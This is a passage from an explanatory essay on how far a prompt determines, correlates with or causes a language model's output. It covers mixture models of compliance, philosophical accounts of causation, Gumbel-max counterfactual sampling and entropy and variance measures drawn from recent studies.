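(The calculation assumes that each source is as likely to obey the second order as the first. A character who has already refused would probably be more stubborn than that.)

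The average probability of compliance over the two possible first sentences is still 0.90, so drawing a sentence doesn't make the model less likely to comply overall. It separates the runs into a large group that will probably continue to comply and a small group that probably won't.

In this example, repeating the order after a refusal doesn't change the weights if the repetition is equally likely in both kinds of text. The refusal was forty times as likely in the story as in the cooperative conversation, so to restore the original weights, the user would have to add something forty times as likely in the conversation as in the story. The user can instead restore the 0.90 by deleting the refusal and generating a new reply.

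On this view, a command is text that makes compliance a likely continuation, and its wording matters partly because of what it suggests about the source. "YOU MUST NEVER OPEN THIS DOOR" is more emphatic than "please keep the door shut", but in fiction, when a warning like that appears in capitals, someone almost always opens the door. If the capitals were three times as likely in the story as in the cooperative conversation, the probability of compliance in the example would fall from 0.90 to about 0.79. A more emphatic order can therefore make compliance less likely on this view, although the numbers here are invented and real models may react differently.

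Wagner and Abend use a simpler version of the formula, in which each source is a rule that always gives one definite answer. They identify three ways to change which rule prevails. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of replies guide the training, changes the prior. Training on examples of good answers changes how the model responds to a given kind of instruction. The third way, and the only one available to someone who just writes prompts, is to change the prompt, for instance by starting it with a few questions and correct answers, which would be unlikely to come from someone who answers badly.

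### Whether the mixture explains anything

A critic can object that almost any distribution can be written as a mixture. For every possible reply, one can invent a source that always produces that reply and weight it by the reply's probability. The resulting mixture matches the model's behaviour exactly without explaining it. A loaded die could be described in the same way, as a mixture of six dice, each fixed to land on a different number.

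The reply is that a mixture makes predictions if it has few sources and they stay the same from one sentence to the next. In the example, a single source that complies with probability 0.902 would fit the first order just as well as the two sources. But if that source treats each order independently, the chance that it complies with the next order is still about 90 percent after a refusal, while the two-source mixture predicts 34 percent. An experimenter could add a refusal to the conversation and see which prediction is closer.

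Bigelow and colleagues found that a single token sometimes redirected nearly all of GPT-3.5's continuations, which is roughly what we would expect from a mixture. This isn't strong support, however, because a network that had simply learned to stay consistent with its own earlier words could behave the same way without containing anything that corresponds to a list of sources. Estimating the sources on some prompts and then correctly predicting the probabilities on others would provide stronger support.

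Shanahan and colleagues avoid part of the objection because they take no position on whether the characters are represented inside the network. They offer the superposition as a vocabulary for describing behaviour. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that we cannot use the vocabulary to explain why a particular command failed. To explain that, we would have to identify the sources and how much weight each one has.

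### What post-training changes

The evidence account works best for a model that estimates how often different continuations appear in human writing. Wagner and Abend argue that post-trained models are meant to produce a good response instead, and that the right probabilities for the two tasks differ.

They give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model that describes the world correctly should assign heads a probability of 0.6. A model that imitates human writing should match how often people write that a coin landed heads, which could be more than 60 percent if people are more likely to write about heads. A model that has to predict the next toss should predict heads every time, because it will then be right 60 percent of the time. If it predicted heads for only 60 percent of tosses, it would be right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

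Even a small change in a prompt can change the task. For example, if "are" comes next in 70 percent of sentences that begin "The keys to the cabinet", a model that imitates writing should give "are" a probability of 0.7. But if the prompt asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should answer "are" with a probability close to 1. Wagner and Abend criticise several earlier studies for treating a gap between these two probabilities as a fault in the model.

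The probability of a reply from a post-trained model doesn't measure how often people write that reply. A post-trained model may give a probability near 1 to the reply that the Earth is round, even though a sample of people would include some who disagree. The argument is theoretical, and Wagner and Abend acknowledge that it simplifies how people produce text. But it rules out the most literal version of the evidence account, in which the prompt selects a passage from something like a library of human writing.

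A weaker version of this view holds for post-trained models. The model still produces probabilities and a sampler still draws from them, so the prompt fixes only a distribution. The mixture formula can still apply if its sources are different ways of answering instead of human authors. Wagner and Abend describe training on human feedback as a change to the prior in that formula.

In the two-source example, suppose post-training raises the weight of the cooperative source from 0.9 to 0.999 and changes nothing else. The command then works with probability 0.98. More importantly, a stray refusal now reduces the weight of the cooperative source only to 0.96, so the next order still works with probability 0.95, compared with 0.34 before. Real post-training also changes how each source behaves, and researchers have measured how much it narrows the range of replies.

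Supporters of the view lose a convenient way to predict a model's behaviour once the model has been post-trained. With a base model, a user can ask what sort of document would contain the prompt and what would come next in it. With a post-trained model, that question can give the wrong answer, because the company may have trained the model to often give a response that hardly anyone would write. The user has to run the model to find out how likely each response is.

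### Whether "correlated" is the right word

A trained network calculates the probabilities of possible outputs from the prompt. People who think the prompt fixes only a distribution sometimes say that the output is merely correlated with the prompt, which misleadingly suggests that the two just happen to go together. In human writing, requests and replies often are related in this way. A polite request and a helpful answer tend to appear on the same page because both come from the same kind of conversation. Training turns this pattern into a computation in which the words of the prompt make a difference.

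Supporters of this view can keep it without using the word "accidental". Shanahan and colleagues define a language model as a probability distribution conditional on the text so far, which does not require the connection between prompt and reply to be accidental. Whether the prompt also causes the reply is a separate question, discussed under the third view.

A distribution can leave very little to chance, so "merely" is misleading too. Tufino's students wanted to know why a model that answers at random keeps giving the same correct solution to ordinary physics exercises. He explains that the sampler works the same way in both cases, but "think of an object" allows thousands of continuations, while a physics exercise allows very few. If a prompt gives one answer a probability of 0.999, the sampler still draws at random, but a user who asks ten times has a 99 percent chance of getting that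 answer every time.

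## The view that the prompt causes the output without determining it

According to the third view, a prompt causes a reply by making it more likely, without guaranteeing it. Smoking causes lung cancer in the same sense, although many smokers never get the disease. The view rejects the assumption, common in arguments about prompts, that a prompt must either determine the reply or be merely correlated with it.

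Supporters of this view can accept that the complete input allows only one reply, and that the prompt alone determines only a probability distribution over replies. They add that the prompt is one of the causes of whatever reply appears.

### Causes that do not guarantee their effects

Many philosophers have held that once a cause is in place, its effect must follow. G.E.M. Anscombe argued against this idea in *Causality and Determination*, her 1971 inaugural lecture at Cambridge (published in Italian as Anscombe, 2002).

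We can know that one thing caused another without knowing whether it had to. If someone comes down with a contagious disease after exactly one contact with a person who has it, we would say that the contact caused the illness. But if the patient had asked a doctor beforehand whether they would catch the disease, the doctor could probably have said only that they might. Similarly, a user who asks for a poem about otters and gets one knows why it is about otters, without knowing whether the model could have written about something else.

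Anscombe argues that causation is essentially a matter of effects coming from their causes, and that whether a cause made its effect inevitable is a separate question. She borrows an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which a Geiger counter beside some radioactive material sets off a bomb if its reading gets high enough. It is not determined in advance whether the bomb will go off, but if it does, there is no doubt about what caused the explosion. Anscombe calls a cause non-necessitating if it can fail to produce its effect without anything interfering. A prompt that gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.7 fits this definition, because about three runs in ten produce a different answer without any interference.

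Anscombe also separates "determined" from "caused", which people often use interchangeably. An outcome is determined if something rules out all the alternatives before the outcome happens, but nothing has caused it until it happens.

*What does Causality have to do with Necessity?*, a later defence of the lecture, points out a gap in the contagion argument. Someone who believes that causes necessitate their effects can say that the contact was only part of the cause. The whole cause would also include the length of the contact and the patient's age and vaccination status, and all of this together may have made the illness inevitable. Anscombe answers that we have no reason to assume that such a complete set of conditions always exists.

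Such a set exists for a language model, because the complete input allows only one reply. But the third view is about the prompt, which is only one part of that input and does not make the reply inevitable by itself. The view can therefore be true even if the sampler is not truly random.

The idea that effects come from their causes is also too broad to show which parts of a prompt matter. A model computes its reply from every token in the prompt, so the reply comes from the commas as well as from the request. To find out which parts matter, we have to compare the replies with and without them.

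### Raising a probability

In 1970, the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed, roughly, that a cause is an earlier event that makes its effect more probable, unless something even earlier explains the connection. If adding "Answer in French" to a prompt raises the probability of a French reply from 0.01 to 0.98, the instruction counts as a cause, even though one reply in fifty is still in another language. The exception rules out cases like a falling barometer, which makes a storm more probable only because low air pressure causes both.

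Other counterexamples are harder to deal with. Suppose two of Feynman's bombs, each with its own Geiger counter, stand beside the same shed. Each bomb makes the shed more likely to collapse. But if only the left bomb goes off, the right one did not cause the collapse, even though it had raised the probability.

A cause can also make its effect less likely. The standard example is a golfer whose bad shot hits a tree and bounces into the hole. A prompt can do this too. Suppose a model gets a calculation wrong in 20 percent of runs, and adding "work through it step by step" reduces this to 10 percent. In one run, the model makes a mistake in step three that leads to a wrong answer. The instruction halved the chance of a wrong answer, but this wrong answer came from a step the model wrote because of the instruction.

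Probabilities can show whether a kind of prompt tends to produce a kind of reply, but not always what produced the reply in a particular run. *What does Causality have to do with Necessity?* draws a similar distinction between recent philosophers of causation, who have mostly studied general tendencies and which facts are relevant to an effect, and Anscombe, who was interested in particular processes, such as someone scraping a plate clean.

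### Typing a different prompt is an experiment

Even general tendencies are easy to misread. Suppose a company searches its chat logs and finds that its assistant solved the user's problem in 82 percent of chats where the prompt contained "please", and in 66 percent of the others. It may be that the assistant solves 90 percent of easy problems and 50 percent of hard ones, whether or not the user is polite. If 80 percent of the polite prompts were about easy problems, compared with 40 percent of the others, we get exactly these figures:

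$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.66$$

In this example, "please" has no effect at all.

The interventionist theory of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, avoids this mistake by asking what an experiment would show. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X from outside, without affecting Y in any other way, would change Y or its probability. Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable to the value x from outside. The company could take one set of prompts, run each with and without "please", and find no difference:

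$$P(\text{solved} \mid do(\text{please})) = P(\text{solved} \mid do(\text{no please}))$$

A user who changes the prompt but keeps the same model and settings is running an experiment. The user chooses the prompt, and nothing else that affects the reply has to change with it. If the distribution of replies changes, the new prompt caused the change. The prompt and the replies are therefore not merely correlated, even when the effect is small.

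The experiment measures the effect of the whole edit. Replacing "fix this" with "could you possibly fix this" makes a request more polite, but also longer and less direct, so any of these differences could explain a change in the replies.

### One prompt at Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, called association, intervention and counterfactual. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies these levels to language models, partly because researchers in the field often use the terms loosely. The table gives a question about the word "please" for each level.

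| Level | Question | What we need to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do prompts with "please" get solutions more often than other prompts? | Chat logs |
| Intervention | If we add "please" to a prompt, does a solution become more likely? | Many runs with and without the word |
| Counterfactual | This prompt contained "please" and the reply solved the problem. Would it have done so without "please"? | The noise in this run, and the rule that turns noise into tokens |

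Running the prompt again without "please" doesn't answer the counterfactual question of what the original run would have produced without that word, because the new run uses new random numbers. We would have to remove "please" and reuse the original random numbers.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the language model as a structural equation model, a set of equations in which each variable is a fixed function of other variables and some noise. All the randomness therefore comes from the noise. They also need an equation that specifies how the chosen token depends on the noise.

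### The Gumbel-max trick

That equation is the Gumbel-max trick, the method that SGLang uses for sampling with a seed. For each token v, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into a noise number g, which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution:

$$g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$$

For example, the random numbers 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50 give the noise numbers -0.19, 1.50 and 0.37 from the earlier SGLang example. As before, the sampler picks the token with the highest sum of logit and noise.

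We can see why this gives every token its softmax probability by turning the choice into a race. Give each token an arrival time:

$$t_v = e^{-(z_v + g_v)}$$

The highest total now corresponds to the earliest arrival. With Gumbel noise, the arrival times behave like waiting times for random events, and token v's event happens at an average rate of

$$\lambda_v = e^{z_v}$$

For the toy tokens, the rates are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Token v wins if it arrives at some time t while all the others are still on their way. Adding up the chances of this over all times gives

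$$\int_0^\infty \lambda_v e^{-\lambda_v t} \prod_{w \neq v} e^{-\lambda_w t}\, dt = \frac{\lambda_v}{\sum_w \lambda_w}$$

The result is the softmax formula, which gives the first token in the toy example a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. The trick also works with top-k and top-p sampling if the program first gives the excluded tokens a very large negative logit.

### Recovering the noise behind a text

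Usually nobody has recorded the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from the text, one token at a time, with a method called hindsight Gumbel sampling. At each position, they can compute the logits, and they know which token the model produced.

They first draw the winner's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. For the toy tokens, the shift is log 11.11, or 2.41. This distribution is the same whichever token won. They then draw every other token's total from that token's own distribution, allowing only values below the winner's total. Subtracting each token's logit from its total gives its noise number.

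The second toy token in the table is the one that appeared in the text. We recover noise that could have produced it, then reuse that noise in a changed model with different logits.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit in the original model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total drawn for the original model | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Recovered noise | -0.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Logit in the changed model | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
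| Total in the changed model | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

With this noise, the changed model would have picked the first token. If the first two logits had changed only to 2.6 and 0.6, adding the noise would have given 2.2 and 2.5, and the model would have picked the second token again.

Many sets of noise numbers could have produced the same text. The method picks one of these sets at random, and it will not be the set the computer used. The result is therefore one text that might have appeared. Repeating the procedure gives an estimate of how likely each alternative was.

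### What happened when researchers replayed the noise

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to test whether edits to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, two small and now old models, have side effects. One technique they tested, MEMIT, replaces a single fact by changing some of a model's weights. They used it to change the Louvre's location to Rome and koalas' habitat to New Zealand. They also tested two kinds of steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers as it runs, and instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

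For each edit, the original model generated 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens, each starting from the first five words of a Wikipedia sentence. The researchers recovered the noise and replayed it in the edited model. Changing the Louvre's location should rarely affect such sentences. But even MEMIT, the most precise technique, produced texts that differed from the originals by 10 to 15 percent, measured as edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length). In one pair of texts, the subject was an Egyptian weightlifter in the original and a squash player after instruction tuning.

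The researchers also tried 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6 percent of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Some versions also changed other details. In one original text, Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and in the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

A single changed token can account for many later differences, because the model then continues from a different text and the noise for each later position applies to a different set of choices. Edit distances of 10 to 15 percent therefore do not show that the edit directly affected that much of the text. Still, comparing two ordinary runs would have been much less informative, since they usually differ even when nobody has edited the model.

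These experiments changed the model and kept the prompt. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) did the reverse to give students improved versions of their own writing that still resembled the originals. They treated each student's text as if a language model had written it and found noise that would have made the model choose the student's words. Then they changed the prompt to ask for a different score and replayed the noise. A setting called β multiplies the replayed noise, and higher values keep the new text closer to the original.

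The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school students' summaries and university students' essays. A similarity of 1 means the two texts are identical. The score match measures how well an automatic marker's grades agreed with the requested scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model and texts | Similarity without replay | Similarity with replay | Score match without replay | Score match with replay |
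|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, summaries | 0.314 | 0.560 | 0.183 | 0.168 |
| Extra training, summaries | 0.324 | 0.391 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| No extra training, essays | 0.305 | 0.402 | 0.188 | 0.148 |
| Extra training, essays | 0.224 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.404 |

Replaying the noise made the new text more like the student's in all four cases, but made the model worse at producing the requested score. The loss was small for summaries and large for essays when the model had extra training on student writing. Four teachers compared the replayed summaries with ones from a prompt that asked for minimal edits. They judged the replayed version more similar to the original in 64 comparisons and less similar in 39, with 97 ties, and found neither version clearly more useful.

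These texts are not strict counterfactuals. The main tests multiplied the Gumbel noise by β, which was 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays. Multiplying by 0.1 is equivalent to sampling at temperature 0.1, but the recovered noise corresponded to temperature 1. McNichols and colleagues also acknowledge that students plan and revise, unlike a model writing one token after another. The results show that reusing the recovered noise can preserve much of a text when the prompt changes, but they don't show what a student would have written.

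### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

So far, every replay has used the Gumbel-max trick. Another sampler could give the same probabilities but lead to a different conclusion about what would have happened.

Suppose a model can reply only "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is 0.7 with prompt A and 0.5 with prompt B. A user entered prompt A and got "yes". Would prompt B also have produced "yes"?

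A fixed-order sampler draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if the number is below the model's probability for "yes". That probability is 0.7 under prompt A and 0.5 under prompt B. Because prompt A produced "yes", the number must have been below 0.7. The same number gives "yes" under prompt B only if it is below 0.5, so the probability that prompt B would also have produced "yes" is 0.5/0.7, or 5/7.

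A swapped-order sampler puts "yes" at the left end for prompt A and at the right end for prompt B. The dart still landed between 0 and 0.7, but prompt B now gives "yes" only if it landed above 0.5, which has a probability of 0.2/0.7, or 2/7. A sampler could swap the order without anyone intending it, for example if it put the most probable token first and "no" became slightly more probable than "yes" with prompt B.

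The table shows how often each sampler would produce each pair of replies if every throw counted for both prompts.

| Reply to A | Reply to B | Fixed-order sampler | Swapped-order sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.3 |
| No | No | 0.3 | 0 |

Both samplers produce "yes" 70 percent of the time for prompt A and 50 percent of the time for prompt B, so counting replies would not show which sampler is in use, even after a million runs of each prompt. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) discusses the general problem that data from observations and experiments do not reveal which mechanism turns the noise into outcomes, even though different mechanisms imply different counterfactuals.

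When people say "it said this because of my prompt", they often mean that the other prompt would not have produced the same answer. In this example, the probability that it would not have is 2/7 with the fixed-order sampler and 5/7 with the swapped-order one. Other samplers with the same probabilities can give any value between these two, but none outside them.

### Whether a rule can pick the right sampler

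The swapped-order sampler seems perverse. In 30 percent of throws, it gives "no" for prompt A and "yes" for prompt B, even though prompt B makes "yes" less likely. A rule called counterfactual stability forbids this. Lorberbom and colleagues explain that, under this rule, an outcome i may change to j only if j has become more probable relative to i. If p stands for the probabilities before the change and q for those after it, the condition is

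$$\frac{q_j}{q_i} > \frac{p_j}{p_i}$$

The ratio of "no" to "yes" rises from 0.3/0.7 under prompt A to 0.5/0.5 under prompt B, so the rule allows a "yes" to become a "no" but not the reverse. Every "yes" under B must therefore have been a "yes" under A, and the probability that a "yes" under A stays a "yes" under B must be 0.5/0.7, or 5/7. The Gumbel-max trick satisfies the rule and gives the same figure.

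With more than two possible replies, the rule no longer guarantees a single answer. Suppose prompt A gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and prompt B gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Lorberbom and colleagues prove a formula for the probability that a Gumbel-max sampler produces reply i both times. It can be written as

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j m_j}$$

To find m_j, we divide the probability of reply j by that of reply i under each prompt and keep the larger result. For "yes", this gives 1 for "yes" itself and 0.8 for each other reply, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.8), or about 0.385. If prompt A produced "yes", the probability that prompt B would also have produced it is therefore 0.385/0.5, or about 77 percent. But a dart sampler that arranges the pieces in the order "yes", "no", "maybe" gives "yes" for every throw below 0.5 under either prompt, so with that sampler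 the probability is 100 percent. Both samplers satisfy the stability rule for this pair of prompts, although the dart sampler can violate it with other probabilities.

We can't always choose a sampler by looking for the one that changes the fewest outcomes, because Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single sampler does this for every pair of distributions once there are three or more possible outcomes. They suggest choosing a mechanism to suit the task, such as one that gives more precise estimates of average effects. This is sensible for estimating averages, but we can't use it to learn what would have happened in a particular run.

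Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel-max trick differently. They assume that each option gets a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, an approach that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice. Under this assumption, only Gumbel noise gives softmax probabilities for more than two options. They admit that they are relying on precedent, and a programmer can write a sampler that works another way.

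### What the code can settle

In medicine, this problem may have no solution, because when a patient recovers after one treatment, nobody can look up the rule that would have decided the outcome of another. For a language model, someone wrote that rule, so an engineer who knows that the server uses the fixed-order sampler can rule out the 2/7 answer. If the engineer also has the seed and software that keeps the numerical environment constant, they can run prompt B and observe the output.

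This is a good reply to anyone who says that counterfactuals about language models are meaningless, but the answer to such a counterfactual may still depend on details that have nothing to do with language. If the provider replaced the fixed-order sampler with the swapped-order one, no probability would change, but many answers that had counted as happening "because of" a prompt would no longer count, and others would start to.

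The meaning of "keeping the noise fixed" can also be unclear. Some text watermarks, for example, compute each random draw from a secret key and the few preceding words. If those words differ between two prompts, the same key can produce different draws, so the noise depends partly on the text. An engineer could hold either the key or the draws fixed, and the two choices might lead to different outputs.

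Followers of Anscombe can deny that causation depends on the counterfactual. She objects to defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened, because another cause might have produced the same effect instead. Even if prompt B would also have led to "yes", this particular "yes" came from prompt A. That is true whichever sampler the server uses, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether the wording of prompt A made a difference.

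The choice of sampler matters less to that user as the prompt's effect grows. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.98 to prompt A and 0.02 to prompt B. Prompt B would have given "yes" in at most 0.02/0.98, or about 2 percent, of the cases where prompt A did, even if every random draw that gives "yes" for prompt B also gives "yes" for prompt A. After getting "yes" from prompt A, the user can therefore be about 98 percent sure that prompt B would have led to a different answer, without knowing anything about the sampler.

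## How much of the output the prompt fixes

Supporters of all three views can agree that some prompts control the reply more than others. So we can ask how much of the variation in replies comes from the prompt, as well as whether the prompt determines the reply.

### Measuring the prompt's share

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If p(y) is the probability of each possible reply y, the entropy of the reply is

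$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when only one reply is possible, 1 when there are two equally likely replies, and 2 when there are four.

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the reply before we know which prompt the user typed. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the prompt X, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is the difference between the two:

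$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Suppose a shop's chatbot gets four questions equally often, about opening hours, returns, delivery and prices. Each question has its own correct reply, which the chatbot gives 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it gives one of the other three replies at random. All four replies are equally common overall, so H(Y) is 2 bits. Once we know the question, the correct reply has probability 0.9 and each of the others has probability 1/30:

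$$H(Y|X) = -0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 3 \times \tfrac{1}{30} \log_2 \tfrac{1}{30} \approx 0.63$$

The mutual information is therefore about 1.37 bits, and the prompt accounts for 69 percent of the entropy. This share would be zero if the chatbot ignored the question, and 100 percent if X included the seed and the rest of the complete input.

The share of the output that the prompt fixes can change even when the chatbot gets no better or worse at answering. If 97 percent of customers ask about opening hours and 1 percent ask each of the other questions, there is little variation for the prompt to explain. If the questions are equally common again but the chatbot picks at random among eight wordings of each reply, the choice of wording adds 3 bits of uncertainty unrelated to the question.

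| Case | Entropy of replies | Entropy once we know the prompt | Mutual information | Prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common questions | 2.00 | 0.63 | 1.37 | 69% |
| Nearly everyone asks about opening hours | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 16% |
| Equally common questions, eight wordings per reply | 5.00 | 3.63 | 1.37 | 27% |

No single percentage can describe how much of a model's output the prompt fixes, because the figure depends on which prompts the researchers compared and what they measured in the replies.

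### Ideas for a plastic bottle

When researchers can score replies with a number, they often use variance (the average squared distance from the mean) instead of entropy. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. One of their ten prompts was a plain request, and five used common prompting techniques, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. The other four made small changes to the plain request, such as adding spelling mistakes.

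In December 2025, the researchers ran every prompt 100 times on every model, using each provider's default settings. They used software to score the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, then averaged the scores within each reply. They also counted the ideas. The table shows where the variance came from.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
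| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of one prompt on one model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 10.8 percent is the remainder after subtracting the other three figures. The pairing of prompt and model matters because a prompt can work well on one model and badly on another. Grok 4.1 produced the most original ideas of any model with a prompt that described it as the most creative person on the planet, but ranked 11th with some other prompts.

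Someone who has already chosen a model can ignore the variance between models. The prompt accounts for about 82 percent of the remaining variance in originality and 31 percent of that in the number of ideas. These figures include the effects of particular pairings of model and prompt.

The prompts had little influence on how many ideas the model gave, but none of them asked for more or fewer, as Haase and colleagues acknowledge, so the 4.2 percent does not show that prompts are bad at controlling the number. A prompt that said "list exactly five" would probably have had a large effect. One of their prompts had almost complete control over a feature it did mention. It forbade titles and colons, and 99.99 percent of the ideas that came back had no colon.

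The 10.6 percent for originality probably understates the role of chance, because the average reply contained about 48 ideas and averaging their scores removes much of the random variation. A user who wanted only one idea would see more variation between runs. The study used only one object, so the percentages could be quite different for other tasks.

### The purpose of a request and its wording

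Two prompts can differ because their users want different things or because they want the same thing and phrase it differently. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, separated these effects for questions with numerical answers. If v is the number in the reply, g the user's purpose and p the exact prompt, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(E[v|g]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(E[v|p]\,|\,g)] + E[\mathrm{Var}(v|p)]$$

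The first term measures how much the average answer changes with the purpose. The second measures how much it changes with the wording when the purpose stays the same. The third is the variance between repeated runs of the same prompt. Kunievsky and Evans also give a version for non-numerical replies, which uses entropy and mutual information instead.

They wrote 15 questions and changed the purpose of each by changing one detail, such as the income in a question about tax. To get different wordings, they had a language model translate each question through two other languages and back into English. For each question, they ran every combination of 50 wordings and three values of the detail 50 times at temperature 1. The table shows three of the questions for two of the five models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have 8 and 70 billion weights.

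| Question | Model | Purpose | Wording | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax on a given income | 8B | 59.3% | 1.8% | 38.9% |
| Federal tax on a given income | 70B | 93.3% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Trucks needed for a given number of boxes | 8B | 2.4% | 4.8% | 92.8% |
| Trucks needed for a given number of boxes | 70B | 80.5% | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Injury costs saved by a given budget for sidewalk repairs | 8B | 0.7% | 4.3% | 95.0% |
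| Injury costs saved by a given budget for sidewalk repairs | 70B | 1.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% |

The larger model was much better at adjusting its answer to the income or the number of boxes. Neither model's answer depended much on the budget for sidewalk repairs, probably because the question leaves so much to guesswork. Across all 15 questions and five models, wording accounted for less than a tenth of the variance in 65 of the 75 combinations.

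A few extreme answers can dominate a variance. The 8B model's estimates of the number of trucks had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 58 trucks, compared with 1.6 for the 70B model. Gemma 3 12B's estimates of how many kilos a person would lose on a month's diet had a standard deviation of about 5,500 kilos. Either some of the replies were absurd, or the software that extracted the numbers made mistakes. So when purpose accounts for only a small share of the variance, the model may have ignored what the user wanted, or a few extreme numbers may have dominated the total.

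### Asking the same question ten times

Multiple-choice questions allow only a few answers, so they avoid wild numbers. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question in MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. The table gives the percentage of questions on which four of the models were consistent.

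| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 74 | 49 | 34 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79 | 62 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 96 | 94 |

Average accuracy hid most of this variation. Llama 3 8B Instruct got 64.5 percent of answers right at temperature 0.3 and 61.6 percent at temperature 1.0, even though the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 79 to 50 percent. Consistent answers can be wrong. Mixtral 8x7B, another model in the study, was consistent on 99 percent of the questions at temperature 0.3, but on 29 percent of them it consistently gave a wrong answer.

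Pinhanez and colleagues treat nine matching answers out of ten as equivalent to a success rate of 0.99, which is too generous. A model that picks its favourite answer with probability 0.9 would pass the test 74 percent of the time:

$$0.9^{10} + 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.74$$

The researchers also usually stopped the models after three tokens, so the models had to answer immediately. In a longer reply, tokens sampled earlier could lead a model to a different answer.

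### Where the variation sits in a reply

Entropy usually grows with the length of a reply, so it is easier to compare replies by their average entropy per token. The branching factor turns this average into a number of options. If H is the entropy of a whole reply, measured with natural logarithms instead of base 2, and N is the number of tokens, then

$$B = e^{H/N}$$

A branching factor of 1 means that every token is certain, and a branching factor of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The toy vocabulary with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 has a branching factor of about 2.3, which is less than 3 because the three tokens are not equally likely.

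In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured branching factors mainly for models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The branching factor usually fell as a reply got longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, they replaced the start of a model's reply with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more. The models therefore seem to become more predictable partly because they are continuing their own writing.

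A low branching factor still allows many different replies. A branching factor of 1.2 throughout a 100-token reply gives as much uncertainty as a choice among about 80 million equally likely replies. The same average is also possible whether the uncertainty is spread evenly over the reply or concentrated in a few places. Every token might be slightly uncertain, or nine tokens in ten might be certain while every tenth has about six equally likely options.

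Real replies are closer to the second pattern, as *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found for step-by-step reasoning. Bigelow and colleagues use the term "forking token" for a token that changes the answer, such as the one that began the name Mia Sara. In one physics problem, GPT-3.5 wrote "a =" and then either 9, with probability 0.54, or 8, with probability 0.29. This digit decided between two of the possible answers, 9.8 and 8.9. Other forks were harder to anticipate. In a problem about an electricity bill, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis at one point and $504 if it didn't.

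Even if a model is unlikely to draw a token that greatly changes its likely answer at any one step, the chance of drawing at least one grows over a long reply, as it does for implausible tokens. Bigelow and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's chance of finishing a reply without drawing any such answer-changing token. The average was 13 percent for MMLU questions and between 18 and 33 percent for each of the other six tasks, five of which were question answering and one a story task.

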